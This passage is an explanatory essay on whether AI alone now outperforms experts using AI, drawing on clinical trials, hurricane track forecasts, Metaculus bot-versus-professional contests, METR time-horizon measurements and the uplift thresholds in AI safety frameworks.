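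Most experiments give people hardly any chance to learn this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. Only ten described experiments that told participants the correct answer after each case. When participants saw the AI's explanations but never learned the correct answers, teams fell short of the better party by 0.31. When participants got both explanations and correct answers, teams came out ahead by 0.30, though the interval around that estimate runs from −0.18 to 0.48. No experiment assigned feedback at random, so other differences between the studies could explain the contrast. Still, the contrast is a good reason to suspect the meta-analysis underestimates people with long experience of a particular AI.

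### Should the doctor stand aside?

In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to become better than doctors with AI at the cognitive parts of medicine. They were responding to the physician Robert Wachter, who expects doctors with AI to provide the best care and AI alone to be medicine's "economy class". They claimed that keeping humans involved to correct the AI's errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics, *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?*, 2026).

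The essay's evidence includes the 2024 meta-analysis and the trial by Goh and colleagues. *Human-AI teaming in healthcare* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds support from 52 clinical studies. It found that AI could improve clinicians' performance, but that teams rarely did better than both the clinicians alone and the AI alone. The essay also cites chess, but that evidence is much weaker because the engine that won in 2017 was only half a point ahead of the best centaurs (human-engine teams) after 20 rounds.

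epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026) raises two further doubts. Nearly all the data come from written cases and simulated tasks, in which somebody has already collected the relevant facts, and two of the four authors have commercial interests in autonomous care. The first matters more, because a doctor who examines a patient may notice something that never reaches the AI. The essay itself makes an exception for radiology, where AI alone hasn't reliably beaten doctors.

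Even if Emanuel and his co-authors are right about accuracy, a hospital could avoid the loss without removing its doctors. For each kind of case, it could record how often doctors correct the AI's wrong answers and how often they change its right answers to wrong ones, then tell them to defer where they do the second more often. The deferral argument is more convincing for an organisation than for an individual. A doctor can't easily tell whether a particular override is a mistake, but a hospital that eventually learns the right diagnoses can tell whether overrides help on average.

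### Time, wages and the cyborg period

Deferring also takes time. In Roemer and colleagues' study, students spent 505 seconds per case with GPT-4o and 287 without it, though those with GPT-4o had to answer each case twice. If a claims handler reads every answer before approving it, the system can decide far more claims without her. She could approve the answers without reading them, but then the company would gain nothing from her work.

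The idea that people and machines will work best together only for a limited time dates back to at least 1960. In his paper *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, published that year, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider expected machines eventually to outdo the human brain at most of what it does, but predicted that until then people and computers working closely together would make the main intellectual advances. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines alone wouldn't solve many problems of military significance before 1980. Licklider estimated that this left about five years to develop the partnership and 15 to use it, but added that the 15 "may be 10 or 500".

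Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher at Charles University in Prague, and colleagues proposed a similar sequence in 2023. In a field's human period, people far outperform AI. In the cyborg period, teams of people and AI far outperform either alone. In the AI period, AI far outperforms people, and teams do about as well as AI alone. Each field has its own sequence, and some may pass through the cyborg period quickly or never leave it.

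In this scheme's AI period, teams only tie with the AI, which fits the deferral argument. The kidney trial doesn't fit this pattern. Specialists with GPT-5 did much better than specialists without it, but much worse than GPT-5 alone. The separate scores of the specialists and GPT-5 would place these cases in the AI period, yet GPT-5 was still very useful to the specialists.

A comment on the scheme proposed defining the periods instead by the best way to spend a project budget of, say, $1,000. In the human period, it is best to spend all of it on people. In the cyborg period, it is best to divide it between people and AI. In the AI period, it is best to spend all of it on AI, and moving even one dollar to a person would make the result worse.

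Unlike the deferral argument, this definition takes into account that a person's wage could buy computation instead. Suppose the insurance company has $1,000 to decide 100 claims. It can spend $900 on handlers and $100 on the system, and score 86. Or it can spend all $1,000 on the system, run it many times on each claim and have it compare its own answers. If that raises the system's score from 80 to 88, claims have entered the AI period, even though the handlers fix more of its answers than they spoil. If it raises the score only to 82, the company should keep the handlers.

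The drawback is that cheaper computation could end the cyborg period in a field even if neither people nor AI systems had become any better or worse. The comment partly guards against this by requiring that, during the cyborg period, both people and AI would still get some of the budget even if their price changed tenfold. It leaves open how to count people who tell the AI what they want.

### The case for testing teams

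*Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI developers should report both how well a new model does alone and how well people work with it. It argues that benchmarks influence what developers build, so a field that tests AI only as a replacement for people will tend to build replacements. Tests of AI alone also give little credit for asking a good question, admitting uncertainty or adapting to a partner.

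Gagan Bansal and colleagues found that the most accurate AI isn't always the best teammate, because people may struggle to predict when it will fail. The override formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose one AI is right 90% of the time, and its users spoil 5% of its right answers and repair half of its wrong ones, for a final score of 90.5%. Another is right only 88% of the time but marks its doubtful answers clearly, so its users spoil 1% and repair 60%, for a final score of 94.3%. A benchmark that tested each AI alone would rank the first higher, even though people do better with the second.

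Tests with people are slow and expensive, and the results vary with who takes part. Kulveit and colleagues reply that developers could screen early versions with simulated users and save real participants for systems close to release. They would also keep testing AI alone, which they consider essential for systems such as self-driving cars. The variation between people is harder to deal with, because a team's score depends on how skilled its members are at using AI. Kulveit and colleagues accept this and suggest that researchers first learn to measure that skill.

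They propose a first test that uses real problems from open-source software projects under four conditions: a person alone, an AI alone, a person working with the AI live, and a person and an AI taking turns. The researchers would record how often people accept or override the AI's suggestions and how often they are right to do so, which would give direct estimates of c and f. Testing whether an AI can beat people who have it would also require giving participants practice with that particular model and feedback on their results. Otherwise the AI might win only because they were new to it.

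## AI alone against experts with their tools: hurricanes and world events

Most of the medical trials used written-up cases with known answers. Forecasts of hurricanes and political events avoid that problem, because nobody knows the outcome when the forecast is made. Forecasters also learn how well they did, usually within days or months, whereas participants in most experiments on human-AI teams never do. In both fields, AI systems working alone now compete with professionals.

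### How an official hurricane forecast is made

The US National Hurricane Center issues an official forecast of each tropical storm's path and strength, normally every six hours. Its forecasters start from many computer models. Some simulate atmospheric physics, and others are AI systems that have learned from past weather how storms develop. The forecasters also use consensus aids, which blend several models. One, HCCA, draws on the models that have been performing best and corrects their biases as the season goes on. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025’s huge hurricanes* explains that meteorologists call all of this "guidance" because every model has shortcomings that a skilled forecaster has to take into account.

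Blending models can give a more accurate forecast than the best single model. If one model puts a storm 60 miles too far west and another puts it 100 miles too far east, their average is only 20 miles off. But if both put it too far east by those same distances, the average is 80 miles off, and the first model alone would have been more accurate.

Google DeepMind's hurricane model became available in June 2025. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that the Center began using it in official forecasts that year, and *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (eNCA, 2026) reports that the Center now ranks it among its best tools. The official forecast is therefore the work of AI-assisted humans, and their tools include the model they are compared with. The version in the comparison, labelled GDMI, is an earlier run adjusted to the storm's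 latest position, so forecasters can see it before they issue their own forecast.

### Less accurate than a model they could see

Google DeepMind (2026) reports that the model's three-day forecasts are on average as accurate as earlier models' two-day forecasts, an improvement that would normally take about a decade. In the 2025 season, the model was the best of 11 and also beat the official forecast, according to Semafor's *Google weather AI’s ‘gobsmacking’ hurricane forecasts* (2025). A week before Hurricane Melissa struck Jamaica that October, the models disagreed about its path, but DeepMind's model correctly predicted both the path and the storm's Category 5 strength (Michigan Public, 2025).

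DeepMind's model did well again in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), by the hurricane specialist Michael Lowry, gives results through 6 September for the Atlantic and the eastern and central Pacific, from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the Center. The model predicted storms' paths better than the official forecast, by as much as 30% at five days. A 30% improvement would reduce an error of 200 nautical miles to 140.

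The AI model gave the most accurate forecasts of storm path. On strength, it only matched the official forecast, and HCCA, an automatic blend, was the most accurate.

These results stop just before the usual peak of the Atlantic season. They also include no Atlantic hurricanes, since the first one of 2026, Isaias, formed in October. Conventional models initially forecast a track towards southeastern Louisiana. DeepMind's model forecast one towards the western Florida Panhandle from the start, and the storm came ashore there, near Destin. A single storm is weak evidence, but this one fits the pattern of the previous season.

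By 2026 the forecasters had a full season's evidence that the model was good. They could have issued its track unchanged, which on average would have been more accurate than the one they drew. The argument that people with an AI can always at least match it assumes that they override it only to improve the score, but hurricane forecasters have another aim.

### Steady forecasts and warnings

A model's forecast track can swing back and forth from one run to the next. Local 10 explains that the Center's forecasters prefer to move a track gradually until they are confident that a shift is real, because officials use it to decide on evacuations. The Center knows that this makes some forecasts less accurate. If the storm really has shifted 100 miles and the forecaster moves the track only halfway, the new forecast is 50 miles off. Average track error measures each forecast separately, so it includes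 those 50 miles but doesn't reflect the value of steadiness.

Hurricane Lowell, which brushed the Hawaiian islands of Kauaʻi and Niʻihau in September 2026, shows how the two aims can conflict. DeepMind's model had a much lower average error than the official forecast. But its predicted track jumped around before settling on an eastward trend, while the Center moved its track steadily east. Franklin thought the official forecast had converged on the right track sooner, which matters because warnings have to go out early enough for people to act.

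Nobody has measured how much of the 30% gap comes from forecasters deliberately keeping the track steady and how much comes from giving too little weight to the best model. Software can also produce a steadier track without human involvement, for example by averaging the DeepMind model's last two runs. If the official forecast were more useful than this averaged track, that would be good evidence that forecasters can tell real shifts from false ones.

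The forecasters also decide which stretches of coast to warn, weighing the harm of an unnecessary evacuation against the danger of a late one. A comparison of track errors shows that AI alone beats AI-assisted experts at predicting where a storm will be, but it doesn't test those decisions about warnings.

### Ten professionals against ten bots

For world events, the most careful comparison comes from Metaculus, an online forecasting platform. It pays ten professionals with excellent records to answer the same questions as AI forecasting systems, known as bots. A typical question from spring 2026 asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in the first quarter. Metaculus chooses the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then combines each group's answers into a team forecast, using the median for yes-or-no questions.

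The teams' score depends on how much probability each gave to what actually happened. If the bots gave it probability b and the professionals gave it probability h, the bots' score on that question is

100 × ln(b / h).

If the professionals give an event a 60% chance, the bots give it 66%, and it happens, the bots gain about 9.5 points. Surprises count heavily, so if the professionals give an event a 2% chance, the bots give it 1%, and it happens, the bots lose 69 points.

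*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the average scores for six rounds. The last column converts each score into the extra probability the professionals typically gave to the actual outcome.

| Round | Bots' average score | Professionals' extra probability |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 12% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 9% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 19% |
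| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | 22% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 1.3% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 0.3% |

The summer difference is far too small to distinguish from chance (p = 0.935). The p-value implies a 95% interval of roughly −6.6 to 6.1, so either side could have a modest lead that there were too few questions to detect. But a gap as large as those of early 2025 is very unlikely.

The best individual professionals still did better than any single bot. In a combined ranking, they took the top four places in the summer and six of the top ten, down from nine in the spring. However, the ranking doesn't quite compare people working alone with bots. In the spring round, each professional had three days per question and could see and discuss the forecasts of nine expert colleagues, while Metaculus hid those forecasts from the bots.

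### Did the professionals use AI?

Metaculus says how much the professionals could see of other people's forecasts, but not whether they could use AI. Many probably did, since de Neufville (2026) writes in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. He works with Preseen, a company that makes forecasting bots, but he is also a forecaster and had argued a year earlier that AI could not compete with the best human forecasters.

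If the professionals worked without AI, the summer result means that AI alone has roughly caught up with humans using conventional tools, and the same professionals might outperform it again if they could consult a good bot. If they already relied on AI, it has roughly caught up with AI-assisted humans, who may be adding little to their tools' output or adding a lot to tools that are much worse than the top bots. Metaculus could test how much AI helps by dividing its professionals into two groups, one that works without AI and one that sees the bots' forecasts before answering.

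This uncertainty also affects a well-known prediction by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026). They predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, particularly teams and "especially if augmented with simple automated tools", at forecasting geopolitical events. They argue that chance limits how well anyone can forecast such events, and that people are already close to that limit. The summer tie is compatible with this. If they are right, forecasting may resemble correspondence chess, in which further improvements no longer affect the result. But it is unclear from the prediction whether a language model counts as a "simple" tool, so people could disagree about whether the prediction has failed.

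The bots may have human help too, since a market price combines the opinions of many traders and a bot that reads it is partly drawing on their judgement. Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects in *Not So Fast* that an AI anchored to market prices will change its forecast whenever the market moves. It describes superforecasters who barely changed their forecast on a question about the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, because the bank had given no real signal, and who turned out to be right. *Not So Fast* responds to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, which concerns a benchmark that compares AI with superforecasters. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in how that comparison turns out, and its remark that Metaculus's professionals lead "by a large margin" fits the results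 of early 2025 but not those of 2026.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is open to both people and bots. Entrants answer new questions about current events each week, and the current season offers $5,000 in prizes (Metaculus, 2026). *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (Hindustan Times, 2026) reports that bots took the top two places in the summer Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won. During the summer, Metaculus forecasters had put the chance of a bot winning at only 15%.

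A win in the Cup is weaker evidence than the contest with the professionals. Alexander says the Cup has about fifty questions, few enough for luck to matter a great deal. Only two people and two bots from the spring top ten were also in the top ten partway through the summer. De Neufville likewise compares such results to exhibition matches.

Entrants in the Cup may also be able to see the crowd's combined forecast, which is on average much better than any individual's. *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results*, Metaculus's analysis of an early 2025 round, reports that the site hid this forecast for the first three to seven days of a question and then revealed it. If the Cup still works this way, both people and bots can use the crowd's forecast after that.

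The Cup also shows how much an AI's ranking depends on which people it is compared with. One of Metaculus's own bots finished 33rd in spring 2026, in the top 3% of 1,130 entrants. But many of those entrants answered only a few questions. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that 33rd place was below the middle among the 54 who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. A bot can easily answer everything, so it ranks much higher when the field includes people who lost interest.

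### Forecasters with an AI assistant

Researchers were testing machine help for forecasters before language models could forecast well. Daniel Benjamin and colleagues reported in 2023 on an earlier competition in which 1,085 people made forecasts on 398 real problems over eight months. Some saw forecasts from statistical models, and others saw only historical data. Skilled forecasters who saw the models' forecasts were more accurate than those who didn't. Forecasts that combined people's predictions with the models' were also more accurate than a baseline from people who had no model forecasts.

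In 2024 Philipp Schoenegger and colleagues, including the psychologist Philip Tetlock, gave 991 people a language model to consult. One group used a version of GPT-4 Turbo that had been given instructions for good forecasting. Another used the same model with instructions to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened before. Both groups were roughly a quarter more accurate than a control group. The second group's improvement is surprising, and suggests that some of the benefit came from talking a question through.

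The control group in that trial used a weaker AI that gave no forecasts, so the result measures the benefit of a better assistant, not the benefit of having an assistant instead of ordinary software. The main comparison was between groups of people, so it doesn't show whether people using the assistant improved on its own forecasts. Both trials used systems far behind today's bots. They show that people can benefit from machine forecasts, but not that a professional with a current bot would beat the bot alone.

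### What the experts still add

Metaculus could learn something about the professionals' contribution without running another trial by averaging the two teams' probabilities on every question and scoring the result. Because the score is logarithmic, and the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, the blend can never score below the midpoint of the two teams' scores. If the teams have equal scores but sometimes disagree, the blend must score higher than both.

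Suppose two events both happen. The bots gave the first a 90% chance and the second 50%, while the professionals gave them 50% and 90%. The teams have equal scores, but averaging their forecasts gives each event 70% and scores about 4.3 points per question higher than either team. This doesn't contradict the earlier proof that combining two forecasters can backfire, because that proof was about the number of correct yes-or-no answers, not scores for probabilities.

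So the summer tie almost guarantees that averaging the professionals' forecasts with the bots' would have improved on the bots' score, though perhaps only slightly. This gives some support to the recommendation in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* to combine superforecasters with AI. It doesn't mean that a professional would improve the bots' forecasts by editing them, since she might change the wrong ones.

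The guarantee weakens as the gap in accuracy grows. In the second quarter of 2025, when the bots were 20 points behind the professionals, an equal blend was guaranteed only to finish no more than about ten points behind them. Hurricane track forecasts may have a similar problem, since the official forecast already mixes the best model with weaker guidance and human caution. Adding a much less accurate forecast is likely to make the result worse unless its errors tend to cancel those of the better one.

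Even a useful human contribution may not be worth its price. Alexander paid $8 for a bot's forecast that took five minutes, while a team of superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks. A government deciding whether to prepare for a war might pay that much for a slightly better probability, but hardly anyone would to predict next month's petrol price. People may also be more useful on questions that contests seldom include. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) lists conditional forecasting, such as estimating how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash, among the abilities that researchers still need to test.

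## Measuring AI against humans whose tools keep improving

The National Hurricane Center's forecasters got DeepMind's model in 2025, which made the official forecast harder for any rival system to beat than it would have been a year earlier. A milestone measured against humans with current tools therefore tends to arrive later than the same milestone measured against humans with the tools of a fixed date. If the milestone is stated in human working time, someone forecasting AI progress can calculate how much later.

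The best-known measure in human working time is the time horizon, developed by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR first pays skilled professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to complete tasks as quickly as they can. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a task's length is usually the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, it counts as a two-hour task. METR then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a curve relating its success to the tasks' length. A curve of this kind has the form

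probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b),

where t is the human time for the task, h is the time horizon, and b controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. If b were 1, the AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. An AI's chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean an even chance on every two-hour task. OpenAI's GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, and always failed on another third.

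*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure and found that the best models had horizons of around 110 minutes, and that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

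Horizons this long are hard to measure precisely. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's tests had few tasks long enough to challenge the model at the time. Successive doublings of the horizon also differ in difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks taking people 30 minutes are barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes, so moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

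### What the timed people could use

METR says that the people it times generally get "the same instructions and affordances as the AI agents", which is close to the rule that Burnell and colleagues recommend. This covers resources such as the files and software that come with a task, but it leaves unclear whether participants could ask a chatbot for help. The natural reading is that they couldn't, because an agent normally has no second AI to consult. If so, METR's hours measure how long people take with the task's tools but without AI help.

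Many of the longest tasks have no measured human time. When METR (2026) enlarged its collection to 228 tasks in January, 31 were eight hours or longer, and METR had timed people on only five of those. It relied on estimates for the rest. An estimator has to imagine doing the task in a particular way, and a programmer who has used AI every day for two years may no longer have a good sense of how long the work takes without it. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the November update added tasks estimated to take people far longer, so the estimators' assumptions probably matter more now.

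A constant error in the human completion times would change a milestone's date by only a few months. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) recalculated the horizons to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would multiply or divide every horizon by 2.3. That is about 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

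An error that grows with task length would distort the growth trend more. ErnestScribbler warns that METR may have used stronger people for harder tasks, which could alter the doubling time, but did not have the data to check. AI help could have a similar effect. If METR timed people on short tasks in 2024 and on long ones in 2026, and both groups used the AI assistants available at the time, the long tasks would look shorter than they should, so the horizon would seem to grow more slowly than it did.

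### How far a moving baseline delays a milestone

To illustrate with invented rates, suppose an AI has a horizon of 40 hours and a milestone requires 640 hours, or 16 working weeks. If the horizon doubles every four months when measured in unassisted hours, meaning the time people need without AI, it will reach the milestone after four doublings, or 16 months.

Now suppose the milestone refers to people with the best AI of the day, which halves their time on the same tasks every 24 months. For simplicity, the two kinds of hours start out equal. After t months the horizon in assisted hours is

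40 × 2^(t/4) × 2^(−t/24) = 40 × 2^(t/4.8).

It doubles every 4.8 months and reaches 640 hours in 19.2 months. By then the AI can do tasks that would take an unassisted person about 1,110 hours and a person with AI 640 hours.

If the unassisted horizon doubles every D months and the time AI-assisted people need for a task halves every P months, the assisted horizon doubles every 1 / (1/D − 1/P) months. The table keeps D at four months.

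| People's time on the same tasks halves every | Assisted horizon doubles every | A sixteenfold rise takes |
|---|---|---|
| (no change) | 4 months | 16 months |
| 24 months | 4.8 months | 19.2 months |
| 12 months | 6 months | 24 months |
| 8 months | 8 months | 32 months |
| 5 months | 20 months | 80 months |
| 4 months | Never | Never arrives |

The delay is modest if people speed up much more slowly than the AI's horizon grows, but it becomes very long as the two rates get closer. If the rates are equal, the AI never reaches the milestone. If people speed up faster than the horizon grows, the assisted horizon shrinks even though the AI is improving.

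A small experiment gives some idea of the real rate. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned them either Opus 4.6 or a newer Anthropic model, Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

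The two models came out less than ten months apart. If people kept speeding up at that pace, their time on a task would halve in under a year. With a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months, a sixteenfold rise would then take at least 21 months instead of about 14. A pilot with one task can't support a forecast, especially when the task is speeding up a script, which suits AI unusually well because it can try a change and measure the result immediately. But the pilot suggests that the 24 months in the example may be too slow.

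### Tasks the AI can do alone

This arithmetic depends on people with AI still doing much of the work. Once their AI can do a task alone, the assisted time falls to the time they need to delegate it and perhaps check the result.

Suppose a programming task takes 40 hours without AI and 25 hours with last year's assistant. This year's model can do the whole task, so the programmer spends only 20 minutes explaining it and 10 minutes reviewing the result. The assisted time has dropped from 25 hours to half an hour, though the task is as difficult as before.

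If people have the same AI as the one being tested, every task it can do reliably becomes short, and only the tasks it can't do remain long. An AI that could run a year-long project alone might then have an assisted horizon of an hour or two, because that is how long somebody needs to describe the project. AI would never reach the 640-hour milestone, however capable it became. The calculation in the table therefore works only for tasks that people's AI can speed up but can't finish.

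The half-hour is still useful to know because it is the human attention the employer has to pay for. How much attention is needed may depend largely on how hard the result is to check. A mathematician who delegates a proof in Lean may only need to confirm that it proves the right statement, while a proposal for a new line of research might take weeks to judge.

The time people take with AI assistance is still a reasonable measure of difficulty for tasks where they have to do the hard part themselves. Some of the work in METR's November update seems to be of this kind. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and that its staff considered none of the designs useful.

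### Two attempts with Claude Code

Comparing the quality of finished work, rather than the time it took, avoids some of these problems. *AppSci-Bench*, published in November 2026, does this for seven business tasks, such as checking suppliers' invoices or handling airline bookings. The contestant builds an AI agent to do each task. A language model plays the customer, who begins with a broad description and gives details only when asked. The benchmark then tests the finished agent on new data.

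Two people attempted each task, and neither had helped write it. They could use the coding assistant Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.8, and had a soft limit of four hours. Their results were compared with those of Opus 4.8 working alone, with up to three hours per attempt. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Agent to build | Two people with Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 alone, average of three attempts |
|---|---|---|
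| Checking invoices | 0.99, 0.99 | 0.72 |
| Summarising customer calls | 0.45, 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Finding policy violations | 0.43, 0.66 | 0.35 |
| Making slides | 0.43, 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Airline bookings | 0.56, 0.68 | 0.61 |
| Questions about customer records | 0.51, 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Bank customer support | 0.09, 0.21 | 0.09 |

Averaged over the seven tasks, people with the AI scored 0.58 and the AI alone scored 0.54. Nearly all of that gap comes from the invoice task, on which the AI's three attempts varied widely. On the other six tasks, both averaged 0.51. The AI beat the better of the two people only at making slides.

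With two attempts per task, and scores as far apart as 0.45 and 0.74, these results can't show which side is better. The AI setups also differed, because Opus 4.8 worked alone in the benchmark's own software, whereas the people used Claude Code. This difference could matter a good deal, since the newer Opus 5 scored between 45% and 59% on the benchmark's main measure, depending on the software and its settings. The comparison also counts only the AI's successful attempts, which favours the AI.

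People uncovered 83% of the customer's requirements, compared with 65% for Opus 5, the best of the models, and 59% for Opus 4.8. This is a plausible explanation of what a person still adds, but it's tentative because, among the strongest models, attempts that uncovered more requirements scored only somewhat better.

The human scores in *AppSci-Bench* are already a fixed-date baseline for Opus 5, because the people had only Opus 4.8, which is considerably worse at these tasks.

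Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects from its staff. An employer's expectations tend to rise as staff get better tools, so a standard like this can become a comparison with humans using current tools without anyone deciding that it should. If next year's models also fall short, this may be because Epoch has come to expect more from its staff.

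### Faster than what?

Forecasters often describe AI's effect on AI research with a multiplier, such as "research now goes twice as fast". The multiplier means little unless they also specify the pace it is measured against.

The AI Futures Project's progress multiplier compares research with AI to the same research without it. A multiplier of 1.5 means that a company makes as much progress in a week with AI as it would in a week and a half without it. The baseline is what today's researchers could do with today's computers and no AI, which nobody observes. It is also becoming harder to test. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that more programmers refused to join a METR trial because they didn't want to work without AI.

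METR's experiment with Fable 5 uses an older AI as its baseline. Its result of 1.8 therefore measures the benefit of replacing the older AI with Fable 5 and excludes any benefit the older AI already provided.

A survey by METR and the Forecasting Research Institute used a historical pace instead. Participants estimated the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, AI would progress as much as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines better algorithms with more computing power. If a developer uses twice as much computing power, and better algorithms halve the amount needed for a given result, effective compute rises fourfold. The median probability was 20% among the eight AI forecasting experts and 8% among the ten superforecasters. The reference is fixed, but a threefold acceleration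 could come partly from companies buying more chips, so it wouldn't by itself show that AI had made researchers three times as productive.

Suppose a laboratory made 10 units of progress a month in 2024, when AI helped its researchers very little, and now makes 24. It would make 18 with last year's AI and 12 with none. Even without AI it would make more than in 2024, because it now has more staff and computers. Its research is therefore 2 times as fast as it would be without AI, 1.33 times as fast as it would be with last year's AI, and 2.4 times as fast as in 2024. All three figures are correct, and a company could report whichever suited it.

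Newsroom America, for example, recently reported that METR found AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, but didn't say what pace this was relative to. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so outsiders also have limited means of checking the figure.

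### Should the baseline move?

The best reason to let the baseline move is that employers compare an AI with the staff they have now. Suppose a programmer needs 40 hours for a job without AI and 10 hours with the AI tools she now uses. A new system does the job alone, equally well, for the price of 20 hours of her time. That is half the cost of her working without AI but twice the cost of her working with it, so a sensible employer wouldn't buy the system. A forecaster who used the 40-hour figure would predict her replacement too early.

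Another reason METR's own hours are a poor guide to replacement is that they describe how long tasks take someone new to a project, such as a freelancer. METR expects that a person who already knew the project would be quicker. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares METR-style horizons with data from inside two AI companies. At 80% reliability, the METR-style horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes this mainly to the messiness of real work, which seems right for a gap that large. But experienced staff with good tools would also need fewer hours for the same tasks, so some of the gap could come from the people rather than the AI.

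The main objection to a moving baseline is that results from different years can't be compared. If AI reaches 90% of the score of AI-assisted experts in both 2026 and 2028, neither may have improved, or both may have become ten times as productive. In the last row of the table, the AI goes from week-long tasks to 16-week ones in 16 months, while its assisted horizon stays at 40 hours. The assisted figure is therefore useless for judging what such a system could do without human help.

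Economists have a similar problem measuring prices, because the goods people buy change from year to year. Statisticians price the old and new goods in the same period and use the overlap to link the two series. AI researchers could likewise time people on one set of tasks with the old assistant and with the new one. In METR's experiment, eight hours with Opus 4.6 correspond to about 4.4 with Fable 5, so at least for that task, a result stated in one kind of hour can be converted into the other.

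This kind of link fails for any task that the new assistant can do alone, because the new time then measures only how long people take to delegate it. Researchers also have to make the link while both models are available, because they can't time people with the old model after its developer withdraws it.

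## Uplift thresholds: comparing people with AI to people with older tools

METR's experiment with Fable 5 compared people who had that model with people who had an older one. Researchers use the term "uplift" for how much better people perform with an AI system than with other specified tools. Both groups were people using AI, so the result doesn't show whether Fable 5 could outperform either group on its own.

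At the insurance company, handlers score 74 with ordinary software, 80 with last year's assistant and 86 with the new system. The new system's uplift is 12 points over ordinary software and 6 over last year's assistant. Neither calculation uses the 80 that the new system scores alone. A system can do very well alone and give hardly any uplift, as GPT-4 did in the trial of American doctors by Goh and colleagues. By contrast, a translation app that makes frequent mistakes would do worse than any professional translator, yet it can greatly help a tourist who speaks no Japanese.

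Uplift is especially important in AI safety, where one of the main fears is that a model will help somebody build a weapon. A model that outscores virologists on a written exam may add less to that danger, if beginners who use it still fail in the laboratory, than a lower-scoring model that gets beginners past the point where they would otherwise give up. AI companies' published safety frameworks set capability thresholds and describe the safeguards a model needs once it reaches them. A threshold based on uplift has to specify who gets the help and what they could have used instead.

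*STREAM (ChemBio)*, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, quotes a definition of uplift studies that compares a model with "status quo tools (e.g. internet search)". Internet search was a good example of those tools in 2021. For many people the status quo now includes AI, so a tester has to decide whether to include AI in the baseline.

### Tools of 2021 and researchers of 2024

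OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) identifies the older tools by year. Its two threshold levels are "High", which requires strong safeguards before a model's release, and "Critical", which also requires them during development.

For biological and chemical weapons, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, "relative to unlimited access to baseline of tools available in 2021". A novice is anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and "counterfactual" means that the help must go beyond what the novice could have had anyway. OpenAI doesn't explain why it chose 2021, but that was the last full year before ChatGPT, so the baseline is roughly a person with a search engine and textbooks.

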